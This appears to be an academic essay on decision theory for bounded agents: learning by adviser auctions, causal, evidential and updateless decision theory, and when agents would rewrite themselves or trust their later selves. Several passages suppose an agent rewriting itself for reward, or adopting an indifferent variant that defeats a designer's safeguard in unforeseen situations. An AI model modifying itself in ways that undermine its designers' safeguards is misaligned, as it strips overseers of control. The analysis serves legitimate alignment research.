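Another adviser always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent cannot predict the digits, the rewards in the test rounds average 0.5, and the adviser's record rises by about 0.01 per test. So the agent must also stop rejecting this adviser. The same holds for advisers that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, so the agent's estimate must be at least ½ in the limit.

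The agent must therefore estimate its reward at no less than the larger of x_t and ½, and because it does not overestimate, it must earn at least that much on average. If it cannot guess the digits, it can do this only by taking the certain reward when x_t is above ½ and the digit when x_t is below ½, in all but a vanishing share of rounds. For example, if the certain reward is 0.6 in every round, the agent learns to take it. An adviser that recommends the digit and promises 0.7 loses an average of about 0.2 per test.

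The same reasoning applies to the program that must choose between a certain ½ and an option that pays 1 only if the program is of the kind that refuses it. Oesterheld and colleagues call this the Simplified Adversarial Offer. An adviser that recommends the certain ½ and promises a reward of ½ is always right, so the agent must eventually earn at least ½ per round on average. The other option pays nothing whenever the agent takes it, so the agent learns to take the certain ½ almost always. This creates no contradiction, because the agent never has to state what the other option would have paid.

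Suppose the agent has two advisers with the allowances described above, and the first wins ties. The first recommends the certain ½ and promises ½, while the second recommends the other option and promises 1. The second adviser wins the auction around rounds 20, 145, 1,070, 7,900, 58,000 and 430,000, and the agent gets nothing each time. Over a million rounds, these six tests reduce its total reward from 500,000 to 499,997.

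Theories of learning often require an agent to minimise regret, the difference between what it received and what it could have received from another option. In the adversarial offer, an agent that does not randomise always has a regret of ½. If it takes the certain ½, the other option would have given it 1. If it takes the other option, it gets nothing when it could have had the certain ½.

Minimising regret can also lower the agent's reward. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a choice in which the first option gives a reward of ¼ + q/2, where q is the probability that the agent chooses it, and the second option gives q/4 more than the first. An agent that always takes the first option gets ¾ but has a regret of ¼. An agent that always takes the second gets only ¼ but has no regret, because the two options give the same reward when q = 0. In this case, it seems better to judge the agent by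 the rewards it receives than by its regret.

### What such agents can count on

The results for π and the adversarial offer are instances of more general theorems. Suppose that in every round t the agent can efficiently compute an amount L_t and identify an option that pays at least L_t if the agent takes it. In the long run, a BRIA whose advisers include all efficient procedures will then earn at least the average of L_t per round. So if the agent can always secure a certain amount, no scheme can keep its average earnings below that amount indefinitely, although it may lose money while it learns.

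A second theorem covers options with random rewards whose expected values are easy to compute. In the long run, a BRIA earns at least as much as it would by always taking such an option. When all its options are of this kind, it learns to choose the one with the highest expected reward. The agent therefore learns to maximise expected utility without the criterion having to assume it. A third theorem extends this to rewards that are not random but look random to any predictor with the agent's computing power. If the agent could predict them, it might test an adviser mainly in rounds that turn out badly.

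The theorem about games applies to two BRIAs that play the same game in every round. Each will earn at least what it could guarantee itself with a single fixed strategy, whatever the other did. For any pattern of play that gives both players more than this, some pair of BRIAs will settle arbitrarily close to it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose that both players get ⅔ if neither betrays and ⅓ if both do, while a player who betrays alone gets 1 and the other gets 0. A player can guarantee itself only ⅓, by betraying, so two BRIAs can learn to cooperate almost all the time, although each cares only about the current round.

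The proof constructs agents that coordinate their tests. They might cooperate in 97% of rounds and always estimate 0.6, which is less than they earn on average. In the remaining rounds, chosen at random, one agent tests advisers while the other betrays it. An adviser that recommends betrayal and promises 1 gets only ⅓ in these tests, so its record falls by ⅔ each time. The agent never tests this adviser in a round where the other agent cooperates, and the criterion does not require such a test.

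This result shows that the criterion permits cooperation, but it gives little reason to expect cooperation between agents built by different people. The agents in the proof share a source of randomness and follow a plan that somebody made for both. They also keep cooperating only because their tests mislead them about what they would gain from betrayal in an ordinary round. Oesterheld and colleagues still count the result in favour of their theory, since some other well-known learning methods always end in mutual betrayal.

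An agent can also use logical induction to deal with an opponent whose program it can read. Some programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate only if they can prove in time that the opponent will too, and they treat a nearly finished proof the same as no proof. *Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests using the probability a logical inductor assigns to the sentence "The opponent cooperates", which can change gradually while the search for a proof continues.

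### One bet, and bets that pay off later

Like logical induction, the theory guarantees good behaviour only in the long run. An agent could choose badly for the first billion rounds and still be a BRIA. The criterion doesn't determine the right choice for a single bet on the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π, and the reason to take the 0.6 is experience with similar bets. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this limitation. They point out that Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality avoids it by leaving the problem to the designer. But bounded-optimal programs are usually hard to find, whereas the auction is a general method for building a BRIA.

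A BRIA must keep testing any adviser that continues to promise more reward than the agent itself estimates, however foolish the adviser's recommendations look. Such testing is acceptable if the worst outcome is a reward of 0 in one round, but not if a test could destroy the agent or end the series of decisions.

The theory is also myopic, because it counts only the reward a choice brings in the same round. Suppose an agent that earns 0.5 per round can spend a round rewriting itself, earning 0.3 in that round and 0.6 in every later one. The rewrite would make up for the lost reward within two further rounds. But an adviser that recommends it can reliably promise only 0.3, while one that recommends carrying on can promise 0.5. If the agent faces this choice repeatedly, it learns to decline the rewrite. It could also learn to accept changes that bring 0.6 now and less in every later round.

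A designer could correct for this by adding 0.3 to the reward for the round in which the agent makes the useful rewrite. Like the substitute rewards of Sorg and colleagues, this one might no longer fit when circumstances change, and the designer would have to know in advance which rewrites are useful. Oesterheld and colleagues mention the alternative of letting advisers bid for combinations of decisions, so that an adviser could accept a loss in one round in return for a gain in another. They do not work out what such an auction would guarantee.

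## Which agents would want to replace their own decision theory?

A BRIA turns down a useful rewrite because it counts only the current round's reward. But some agents that count later rewards want to replace their own decision rule even though they calculate perfectly. This happens to agents that follow causal decision theory (CDT), the rule of choosing the act with the best expected causal effects, when somebody can predict what they will do.

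### Paying to be bound

Robert Nozick published the standard example, Newcomb's problem, in 1969. An agent may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A highly accurate predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. According to *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), Nozick argued that there are two seemingly valid ways to reason about the problem.

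A CDT agent reasons that nothing it does now can change what is in the boxes. If it gives probability q to the million being there, taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is, so it takes both. An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) evaluates each option by the payout it should expect if it takes that option. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the EDT agent takes one box, because that is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while taking both is worth $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000.

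Now suppose the CDT agent learns about the game a day before the predictor examines the agent. Binding itself to take one box would cause the predictor to put in the million, so CDT recommends the binding. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) note in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* that a CDT agent should even pay for such a binding if necessary. With these numbers, it should pay up to $979,000. EDT has a similar weakness when both boxes are transparent. Before looking, an EDT agent would bind itself to take one box, but without the binding it would take both once it saw the contents.

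*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) argues that a CDT agent would not arrive at a satisfactory decision rule by rewriting itself. Suppose a predictor scans the agent on Sunday, and the agent can rewrite itself on Monday. The agent would design its successor to take one box from a predictor who scans it after the rewrite, because the rewrite affects that prediction, but to take both boxes from a predictor who relies on Sunday's scan, which the rewrite cannot affect. The successor would then play two otherwise identical games differently because of the date of a scan. The paper's own example is a blackmailer who predicts from the agent's original code whether the agent will pay. A CDT agent would not commit itself to refusing such demands, since the blackmailer already has the code.

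### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

Defenders of CDT can answer that Newcomb's predictor offers CDT agents less money. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore construct a case in which a CDT agent gives money away although it could leave without losing any. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. The day before, she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not take. Both know that her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box he buys contains $3 with probability 0.25, so it is worth 75 cents on average and he loses an average of 25 cents by buying it.

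A CDT buyer buys a box anyway. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted he would buy nothing, box 1 and box 2, respectively. Box 1 then contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These sum to 1 + p₀, so at least one is ½ or more. To him, that box is worth at least ½ × $3 = $1.50, so he expects to gain at least 50 cents by buying it. Once he has paid, he can infer from his own choice that the box is probably empty, and he regrets the purchase.

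In a second version, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will sell the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer foresees that he will buy a box on Tuesday, and he treats this like any other event he can forecast. He expects to lose 25 cents on the box, so he pays the 20 cents to keep his later self from choosing. He loses money for certain, although he could have kept it all by refusing both offers. Philosophers call such a set of offers a Dutch book. An EDT agent on Monday who knew that he would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay, so the loss comes from using CDT on Tuesday.

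A CDT agent that could choose a binding plan on Monday would still bind itself to buy a box. The prediction is already a day old by then, so the agent would value one of the boxes at $1.50 or more. It would prefer a plan to buy nothing only if it chose before the prediction. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a variant of CDT that always follows the plan it would have committed to before its first decision. They find that the variant's choices can depend on trivial matters. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans the agent on Friday, and the agent plays Newcomb's game on Saturday. Under the variant, the agent takes one box because the peppermint decision came before the scan.

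### How causal theorists reply

The seller needs very little accuracy, which matters because a causal theorist could deny that anyone can predict the buyer well enough. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. A CDT buyer then values one of them at $1.05 or more, while the seller pays out about 95 cents on average (0.45 × $2.10). Most people are at least that predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds against people and reportedly won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer is a program without a source of randomness and the seller has its code, she can predict it perfectly. A buyer with a coin would be protected by tossing it, but a seller who can see the toss could respond by emptying the boxes, and a CDT buyer would then not toss the coin.

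Another reply, from Schwarz in *More troublesome sequential choices*, is that the buyer applied CDT wrongly, because Oesterheld and Conitzer let him act on beliefs from before he deliberated. As he comes to favour box 1, he should become more confident that it is empty, which makes box 2 look better. Deciding to buy nothing is no more stable, because then both boxes are probably full. Schwarz concludes that the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how his indecision will end, he makes a profit on average and has no reason to pay the 20 cents. If she can foresee it, no option is stable. Schwarz thinks that buying nothing is then intuitively better than buying a box, although he can understand the view that rationality doesn't settle the choice.

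Schwarz's *A dutch book against CDT?* treats a case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed similarly. Pressing a button costs an agent $1 if a predictor expected it to press, and earns it $1 otherwise. The agent may then bet that her prediction was right, winning 50 cents or losing $1.50. Pressing and then betting loses 50 cents whatever she predicted, yet a CDT agent that initially thinks she probably expected it to press seems bound to do both. Schwarz replies that the agent's beliefs should shift as it deliberates. It could settle on pressing, not pressing or indecision, and a sensible version of CDT picks the best of these, which is not pressing, and then takes the bet and wins 50 cents.

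Schwarz has more trouble with a case from Dmitri Gallow. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the cycle. The predictor has put nothing in the box she expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the one after it, and a debt of $100 in the one before it. Suppose the agent has taken A. If it is going to keep A, B contains $100, and swapping would have been $40 better. If it is going to swap, A contains the debt and B is empty, so swapping is again $40 better. The CDT agent therefore always swaps, and against a perfect predictor it always loses $60, while an agent that keeps its box breaks even. He accepts that CDT recommends the swap and compares the case to Newcomb's problem, since the predictor fills the boxes less generously for CDT agents.

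Schwarz's replies seem good as long as nobody can foresee how the agent's indecision will end, so they help little when the agent is a deterministic program whose code others can read. They also leave the original instability in place, because an agent using any version of CDT that takes both boxes after the prediction would gain by committing to take only one before it. Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss another repair, in which the buyer holds a range of probabilities and judges each option by the least favourable one. He then buys neither box and still takes both in Newcomb's problem, but he no longer maximises expected utility.

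### Doing what one would have committed to

Wei Dai introduced updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. An agent that follows it responds to each observation as it would have chosen to beforehand, using its prior beliefs, so it should have no need to bind itself. The standard illustration is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov described in the same year. Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads.

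Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But once the coin has landed heads, the agent can only lose $10 by paying. CDT and EDT agents therefore refuse, although both would have bound themselves to pay if offered the chance before the toss. A UDT agent pays because it follows the policy that was best in advance. For the same reason, if Alice used UDT in Demski and Garrabrant's card game, she would keep a Low card secret without having to bind herself.

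UDT agents still learn from evidence in the usual way unless their response to it affects what happens in other possible situations. In a variation from Demski and colleagues, Omega's coin has an unknown bias, and the agent sees some practice tosses first. If Omega's payment on tails depends only on what the agent would have done after those same tosses, the agent should estimate the bias and pay only if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the payment depends on how likely the agent is to pay across all the practice tosses it might have seen, the agent should pay regardless of which tosses it saw.

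Dai proposed two versions. E(u | o→a) is the utility the agent expects under its prior beliefs, given that it responds to observation o with action a, and E(u | π) is the utility it expects given that it follows the whole policy π.

- UDT 1.0: after observing o, take the action a with the highest E(u | o→a).
- UDT 1.1: follow the policy π with the highest E(u | π).

UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 can lead to different choices when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, then loses its memory of the choice, learns that this is the second round and presses again. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. An agent using UDT 1.1 compares the four policies and presses green both times. An agent using UDT 1.0 considers one press at a time. If it thinks that its other press is red with probability q, whatever it does now, then it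 expects $5q from red and $10(1 − q) from green, so it presses red when q is above 2/3. It can do this in both rounds and get only $5. If it could bind itself in the first round, it would press green and commit to pressing green again, so UDT 1.0 is not always stable either.

### Why UDT 1.1 has no reason to rewrite itself

Demski and colleagues use these definitions to prove that UDT agents, under certain conditions, do not prefer to modify themselves. In their model, some actions force the agent to respond in a particular way to other observations. For each of these, there is another action that looks the same from outside without forcing the response. For example, a robot that can rewire itself with a soldering iron can also pretend to do so.

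The effective policy eff(π) is π with every self-modification replaced by its harmless twin and the forced responses written in directly. If π is "rewire myself on Monday so that I press green on Tuesday; on Tuesday press red", then eff(π) is "pretend to rewire myself on Monday; on Tuesday press green". The two produce the same outward behaviour. Under the model's assumptions, self-modifications always work and never undo one another in endless loops, so eff(π) always exists.

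The theorem for UDT 1.1 needs one further assumption, Policy Fairness:

if eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then E(u | π₁) = E(u | π₂).

This condition plays the same role as modification-independence in the model of Everitt and colleagues. It requires that an agent's prospects depend only on what the agent does. An environment that punishes agents for walking east is fair in this sense, because an agent can walk another way, but one that punishes agents for being written in a particular programming language is unfair. Any self-modifying policy has the same effective policy as its effective version, which contains no self-modification. Under this condition, the two are therefore equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers a policy that modifies itself.

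Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying. UDT 1.1 picks every response in a single calculation, so no part of the agent has to trust another. A realistic agent can't work through all its policies in advance and has to do some thinking when a situation arises. The theorem covers only agents that foresee all their later choices, so it fails the Vingean principle.

### Trusting a choice one has not yet made

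UDT 1.0 suits the Vingean principle better because the agent chooses each response while unsure what it will do elsewhere. For this rule, Demski and colleagues first add an assumption called Policy Coordination. Let σ be the policy the agent actually follows. For any policy π,

if E(u | π) ≥ E(u | σ), then E(u | o→π(o)) ≥ E(u | o→σ(o)) for every observation o.

So if another policy is at least as good overall, each of its responses must also look at least as good on its own. Suppose that after some observation the agent strictly prefers a self-modification to every ordinary action. By Policy Fairness, eff(σ) is as good as σ. By Policy Coordination, eff(σ)'s response to this observation is therefore at least as good as the self-modification. But eff(σ) contains only ordinary actions, which contradicts the supposition.

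The agent in this proof trusts itself only because its separate choices are assumed to form a good policy together. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable", and they prove another theorem in which the agent reasons about how it will decide. Its first assumption, Limited Self-Modification, is that each self-modifying action m, taken after observation o, forces exactly one response f to exactly one other observation s, and that f is not itself a self-modification.

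In the courier example, the motorway is clear with probability 0.7, and the radio will report in the morning whether it has jammed. The night before, the courier can lock her satnav so that she takes the ring road if she hears of a jam. Here m is locking the satnav, m′ is pretending to lock it, s is the report of a jam and f is taking the ring road. The proof shows that locking is worth no more than the best ordinary action.

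1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, E(u | o→m) = E(u | o→m′ and s→f). Locking the satnav is worth as much as pretending to lock it and then taking the ring road anyway.
2. This is at most the highest value of E(u | o→a and s→b) for any ordinary action a tonight and any response b to the jam. The step needs no assumption, since it only replaces one pair of actions with the best pair.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, that value is at most the highest E(u | o→a and s→"the b of the best pair"). The courier now has only a description of her response to the jam and may not know which road it refers to. The assumption is that she expects at least as much from the description as from the best pair itself.
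4. By Action Coordination, p("the b of the best pair" = "the b with the highest E(u | s→b)") = 1. She is certain that the response that looks best on its own also belongs to the best pair.
5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, p(her response to s = "the b with the highest E(u | s→b)") = 1. She is certain that she will follow UDT 1.0 in the morning. Supposing that she does so therefore adds nothing, which leaves the highest E(u | o→a) for an ordinary action a.

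The courier can thus leave the satnav alone without predicting her choice of road. She only has to know how she will make it.

An appendix proves an earlier version of the theorem from two different assumptions. Faith in Argmax is the assumption that, even given a further fact φ about her response to another observation, E(u | φ and s→"the best b given φ") is at least as high as E(u | φ and s→b) for every b. Naive Action Coordination is the assumption that, if φ concerns an ordinary action, she is certain φ never changes which response to s is best. The conclusion is slightly stronger: pretending to lock the satnav is at least as good as locking it. But the second assumption excludes all cases where the right choice in one situation depends on the choice in another.

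### What the theorems take for granted

The theorems depend heavily on the coordination assumptions. In the game with two buttons, green belongs to the best pair, but red looks best on its own when q is above 2/3. Both Policy Coordination and Action Coordination fail there, so the theorems don't apply in the situation where a UDT 1.0 agent would want to bind itself. The theorems need some such assumption, because their conclusion is false in that situation. Still, a designer who wants to use them would first have to show that her agent will never face a problem of this kind.

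Faith in Joint Argmax is the assumption that bounded agents are most likely to violate. Suppose the courier can't run through tomorrow's calculation tonight, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it will send her into the jam. Locking the satnav is worth 8.8, the same as consulting the traffic tables, while leaving it alone is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0.9 × 6 = 8.62, so she strictly prefers to lock it. Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing which move it is, and they concede that it almost violates the Vingean principle. The proof also requires an agent that can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. There is a method for doing this without contradiction, but no computer could carry it out in full.

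Limited Self-Modification rules out rewrites that change many of an agent's responses at once. Demski and colleagues think they can weaken this restriction considerably, but they expect some limit to remain for agents that learn, because an agent never sees all the consequences of a permanent change to itself.

The fairness assumptions fail if the environment rewards agents for how they think. If someone pays $1,000 to every agent that has rewritten itself, two policies with the same outward behaviour are no longer equally good, and a UDT agent will rewrite itself for the money. No decision rule could avoid this. Oesterheld and Conitzer make the same point about performance, noting that for any decision theory one can invent a problem that rewards people for using a different one. Newcomb's problem is fair in this sense, because the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone she expects to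 take both boxes, whatever their reasons.

Fairness can also fail without anyone deliberately rewarding a way of thinking. Suppose a programmer's system will play the Prisoner's Dilemma against systems whose moves other programmers have fixed in advance. The payoffs are again ⅔ each if both cooperate, ⅓ each if both betray, and 1 and 0 otherwise. She thinks like the other programmers, so she expects 90% of them to fix cooperation if she does and 10% if she does not. Fixing cooperation is worth 0.9 × ⅔ = 0.6. If she leaves the choice to her system, its later decision gives no further evidence about theirs. Betrayal is then worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × ⅓ = 0.4, and cooperation about 0.07. She strictly prefers to fix the move, although an outside observer would see the same cooperation if the system chose it later. A defender of UDT can say that fairness assumptions are meant to exclude such differences.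 That seems acceptable for a first theorem, but in practice a person and the more capable system she builds probably resemble different agents.

Finally, the theorems show only that the agent has no strict preference for modifying itself, so it may be indifferent. As in the model of Everitt and colleagues, it could then adopt a version that behaves differently only in situations to which its prior gives no probability. The agent would lose nothing by its own standard, but a designer who was relying on a safeguard for those situations might lose a great deal. If the agent is indifferent, a small penalty for every rewrite would make it keep its present form, while a small benefit, such as faster code, would make it switch.

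### Are policies and acts different questions?

A causal theorist can accept all of this and keep CDT. *On Functional Decision Theory*, another essay by Schwarz, describes many people playing Newcomb's game. Almost all who take one box leave with a million dollars, and most who take both leave with $1,000. Schwarz still considers it rational to take both, because each player is certain to get $1,000 more that way than by taking one. On this view, the best policy to have can differ from the best act to perform. In counterfactual mugging, for example, the best policy before the toss is to pay, but the best act after heads is to refuse.

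Defenders of UDT often reject this compromise. One argument is that a decision rule should be judged by how well it does on average in a problem, counting every point at which the problem depends on the rule, including those that the predictor only imagines. By this test, rules that tell the agent to pay Omega do better than rules that tell it to refuse, and acts are not scored separately. Another argument is that an agent is a set of decisions with a common purpose, so good advice should not set them against one another, as CDT does when the buyer pays on Monday to stop himself on Tuesday. Demski and colleagues similarly regard a theory that recommends switching to another theory as in some sense inconsistent.

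The causal theorist can reply that wanting to change a rule doesn't prove it wrong. If a billionaire paid people to believe that the Earth is flat, the belief might be worth acquiring, but it would still be false. And the agent who pays Omega after heads knowingly takes the worse of two certain outcomes. Whether refusing to pay counts as a conflict within one agent seems to depend on what the agent cares about. If after heads it cares only about money in the world where the coin landed heads, its aims differ from those it had before the toss, so the disagreement is like one between two people.

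*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) considers another way a CDT agent might reach the best advance policy. If Omega predicts the agent by simulating it, an agent that sees heads might be the simulation. Suppose it assigns that possibility a probability of ½ and cares about the real agent's money. Paying then loses $10 if it is real and causes the real agent to receive $100 if it is simulated, so the expected gain is again $45. The argument is weaker if the predictor relies on a brain scan or statistics, because the agent has less reason to think it might be a simulation.

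Choosing a decision rule for a successor means choosing a policy, so a causal decision theorist and a defender of updateless decision theory (UDT) will often install the same behaviour if all the relevant predictions lie in the future. They disagree about predictions that have already been made, where the causal theorist's successor takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

UDT has a drawback that CDT and EDT avoid, because its advice depends on a prior as well as on the agent's current beliefs. The policy of paying Omega has an expected value of $45 under a prior that gives heads a probability of ½, but a negative expected value under one that puts heads above 10/11. A designer has to decide which prior the agent should consult, and therefore how much of its later knowledge it should set aside. This choice is especially awkward for a bounded agent, because it formed its earliest beliefs about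 mathematics before it had computed anything, and they may be almost arbitrary.

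## When should an agent trust its later self, which has computed more?

An agent can wait and use what it computes in the meantime, rather than rely on its earliest beliefs, provided its later self uses the new knowledge well. If the later self is certain to do so, the agent loses nothing by waiting.

### Free information

In 1967 I. J. Good proved that looking at free information before choosing never lowers an agent's expected utility. Information is free if looking at it changes neither the options nor the value of the outcomes. *Non-Ideal Decision Theory* (Neth, 2023) illustrates the theorem with a two-horse race. A gambler can bet on either horse, winning $1 or losing $2, or decline to bet. She thinks the horses are equally likely to win, so each bet has an expected value of ½ × 1 − ½ × 2 = −50 cents and she declines. But horse A has a three-quarters chance of winning in rain, and horse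 B has the same chance in sunshine. If she hears an accurate weather forecast first, she can bet on the favourite, which has an expected value of ¾ × 1 − ¼ × 2 = 25 cents.

The proof relies on the fact that she is free to ignore the forecast. Let *a* be the option that looks best now, *p* the probability of rain, and V(*a* | rain) the expected value of *a* if it rains. Then

V(*a*) = *p* × V(*a* | rain) + (1 − *p*) × V(*a* | sunshine).

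If the forecast is rain, she takes the option with the highest value given rain. That option is worth at least V(*a* | rain), because *a* is still available. The same holds for sunshine, so her average value with the forecast is at least V(*a*). It is strictly higher unless one option is best in both kinds of weather.

The theorem assumes that she will update by Bayes' rule, so that her probabilities after hearing "rain" are the ones she now has conditional on rain. Neth points out that she must also be certain that she will. In his example, Ann can either decline to bet or bet on the second of two tosses of a fair coin, again winning $1 or losing $2. The tosses are independent, but Ann thinks that if she sees the first, she will, with probability ε, commit the gambler's fallacy and become 90% sure that the other side comes next. She would then bet on that side and, by her present beliefs,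 lose 50 cents on average. Looking is therefore worth −ε/2 dollars, so she should refuse to look.

Refusing to look can be reasonable even when the information is useful. In Neth's second case the coin has an unknown bias, and a first head raises the probability of a second to ⅔. If Ann uses this correctly, she can make a modest bet worth a third of a dollar. If she overreacts, she will make a wild bet worth −$2 by her present beliefs. She does better not to look if the chance of overreacting is above one in seven.

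Neth argues that even if Ann never in fact makes these mistakes, she should not rule them out, because how she will react to evidence is an empirical question, and she may have seen all her friends commit the fallacy. Teachers who mark essays without looking at the names act on a similar doubt. A bounded agent has every reason to expect errors, even if an ideally rational agent would be certain of its own rationality. The courier who locks her satnav because she may miscalculate in the morning is in the same position as Ann.

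### Trusting later prices

Good's theorem does not cover information gained by computation, because an agent that obeys the ordinary laws of probability already knows every mathematical consequence of what it knows. Logical inductors do learn from computation. Their probabilities act as prices that no efficient trader can exploit without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues proved two results about what such an agent believes about its later prices.

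Let E_n(X) be the agent's estimate of a quantity X on day n, and let m be a later day. In the long run,

E_n(X) ≈ E_n(E_m(X)),

so today's estimate is about the same as today's forecast of the later estimate. Suppose a claim costs 40 cents today but the market forecasts a price of 60 cents next month. If the price rises as forecast, a trader gains by buying now and selling then. If it does not, he gains by betting against the forecast. A trader could repeat this whenever such a gap appeared, so the gaps must shrink towards zero.

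The second result is called self-trust. Suppose the agent learns today only that the price of a claim on day m will be above 70 cents. In the long run, it will then value the claim at about 70 cents or more. (The exact statement replaces the sharp threshold with a gradual one, for the same reason that traders' orders must change gradually with the price.)

Ann does not trust herself in this way. If she learned today that she would be 90% sure of tails after seeing a head, she would still give tails a probability of 50%. If a logical inductor kept committing the gambler's fallacy, some trader would exploit its repeated bad prices. Traders remove the errors they can predict, so the inductor can trust its later prices. Like the other results about logical inductors, this holds only in the limit, and on any given day the agent may still be in Ann's position.

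### From later beliefs to later choices

An agent that trusts its later beliefs also needs to know whether to let its later self choose. A restricted tiling theorem partly answers this for logical inductors, and *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* (2018) tries to overcome the theorem's problems.

In the theorem's setting, the agent chooses action 0 or 1 at each step. Its utility is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the whole infinite sequence of actions, but later actions matter less and less. The agent uses a logical inductor to estimate the utility of each option and takes the one with the higher estimate. The proof rescales the utility at each step because the differences between options would otherwise disappear in the limit, making the theorem trivial. The inductor's traders receive a list of the agent's past actions because they might otherwise be unable to work out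 which sequence to bet on.

Let B be another program whose actions the agent can compute efficiently. By the theorem, in the long run the agent expects no gain from letting B act for a fixed number of steps c before taking back control.

The main assumption is that the expected utility of "I act" approaches that of the particular action the agent takes, such as "I take action 1", even if another program chose the last few actions. The number of such histories grows exponentially with c, and the estimates must converge for all of them at a rate with an efficiently computable bound.

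1. The agent takes the action with the higher estimate, so its own next action looks at least as good as B's. By the assumption, "I act" does too. The agent therefore expects no gain from letting B act once.
2. Suppose it also expects no gain from k steps of B. To compare k steps with k + 1, it considers what it will think after the first k. By the result about later estimates, its estimate today is about the same as its forecast of that later estimate.
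3. Its later self will again take the action with the higher estimate, so k steps of B followed by its own choice look at least as good as k + 1 steps of B.
4. Its own actions therefore look at least as good as k + 1 steps of B, and the argument can be repeated up to c.

As with the courier's satnav, the agent only has to know how it will make its later choice. The proof is informal. Someone other than the theorem's discoverer wrote it up, and had not rigorously checked one of the steps about rates of convergence.

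### Why the theorem is hard to extend

The write-up of the proof lists nine obstacles to a more general result, some of which come from decision theory. Because utility depends only on actions, the agent can always work out the utility a different action would have given with everything else unchanged. This makes it a CDT agent, and it learns to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. An EDT agent would instead estimate its expected utility conditional on taking a particular sequence of actions, which involves dividing by the probability of that sequence. But it may give a sequence of 20 actions a probability of only one in a million, and dividing by such a small number turns slight errors into large ones.

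The environment might also predict the agent's action and punish whatever it is. The agent then expects 0 from "I act" but ½ from each particular action, because it cannot tell which one the environment will punish. This violates the main assumption. If the environment keeps simulating the old program after a rewrite, the agent has an incentive to modify itself.

Three more obstacles concern information. A logical inductor does not choose what to think about, so the agent needs either a record of its past actions or a description of itself that still applies after a rewrite. If the agent forgets its past actions, its later self may assume it acted as usual when B was in charge, and the later self's opinion is then a poor guide to what the agent should do now. The agent also gets no feedback on actions it never takes, which is a particular problem for changes to its own code.

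Another obstacle seems more serious. The proof replaces "whatever B does" with a definite list of actions, which the agent can write down only if it can simulate B in advance. It usually couldn't simulate B if B reacted to its surroundings or consulted the inductor's future prices. The proof also replaces the agent's own later choice with a particular action, which creates a related obstacle. These substitutions are unlikely to work for a successor as powerful as the agent, let alone one that has computed more.

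The last obstacle is the number of steps. If the agent tried to look further ahead each day, it would need more and more estimates to be accurate at once, and the number might grow faster than the estimates improve. The agent might then decide not to start, even if it believed that completing every step would bring success, because it would doubt that it would complete them all. If it were 99% sure of completing each of 100 steps, and the risks were independent, its chance of completing them all would be about 37%.

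### Looking one step ahead

*Probabilistic Tiling* avoids some of these obstacles by considering only one step at a time. At each step, a program outputs an action and the program that will choose the next action, as in the model of Everitt and colleagues. The paper tries to prove that, under four assumptions, an expected utility maximiser will always choose another expected utility maximiser as its successor.

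1. "I act" has the same expected utility as the action the agent actually takes. An EDT agent can meet this condition even if a predictor punishes whatever it does, because it then expects 0 from each particular action as well.
2. The environment is fair, so the agent's way of choosing an action does not change what the action is worth.
3. The agent can compute a rival program's next move and copy it. Suppose the environment rewards a dance that the agent only half remembers but another program knows. If the agent can compute the program's next step, it can copy it and keep its own decision rule. If not, it may do better to hand over control.
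4. The agent trusts the estimates of its next self, even on the supposition that its next self will make a particular choice.

Suppose that handing control to a program B looked strictly better to the present agent than handing it to an expected utility maximiser. At the next step, the maximiser could take the same action and choose the same successor as B. By fairness, this would be worth as much as having B in charge. The maximiser takes the best option, so it would do at least as well as B. By the fourth assumption, the present agent should agree, which contradicts the supposition.

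The third assumption again excludes rivals that the agent cannot simulate. The fourth is false in general. In the comments, the author restricts it to suppositions that the next self can settle by the time it chooses, and expresses growing doubt about it. The proof also uses exact equalities, which a logical inductor satisfies only in the limit.

The proof fails if the agent sometimes explores by trying an action at random, because it then does not always take the best option. But if it never explores, its estimates for actions it never takes may be meaningless.

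### A mugging on a digit of π

An updateless agent has a further problem because it judges its options by its earlier beliefs. Suppose Omega replaces the coin in the counterfactual mugging with a binary digit of π that the agent has not yet computed. Omega asks for the $10 if the digit is 1, and pays the $100 if the digit is 0 and the agent would have paid if it had been 1. At first the agent gives each value a probability of ½, so a policy of paying is again worth $45.

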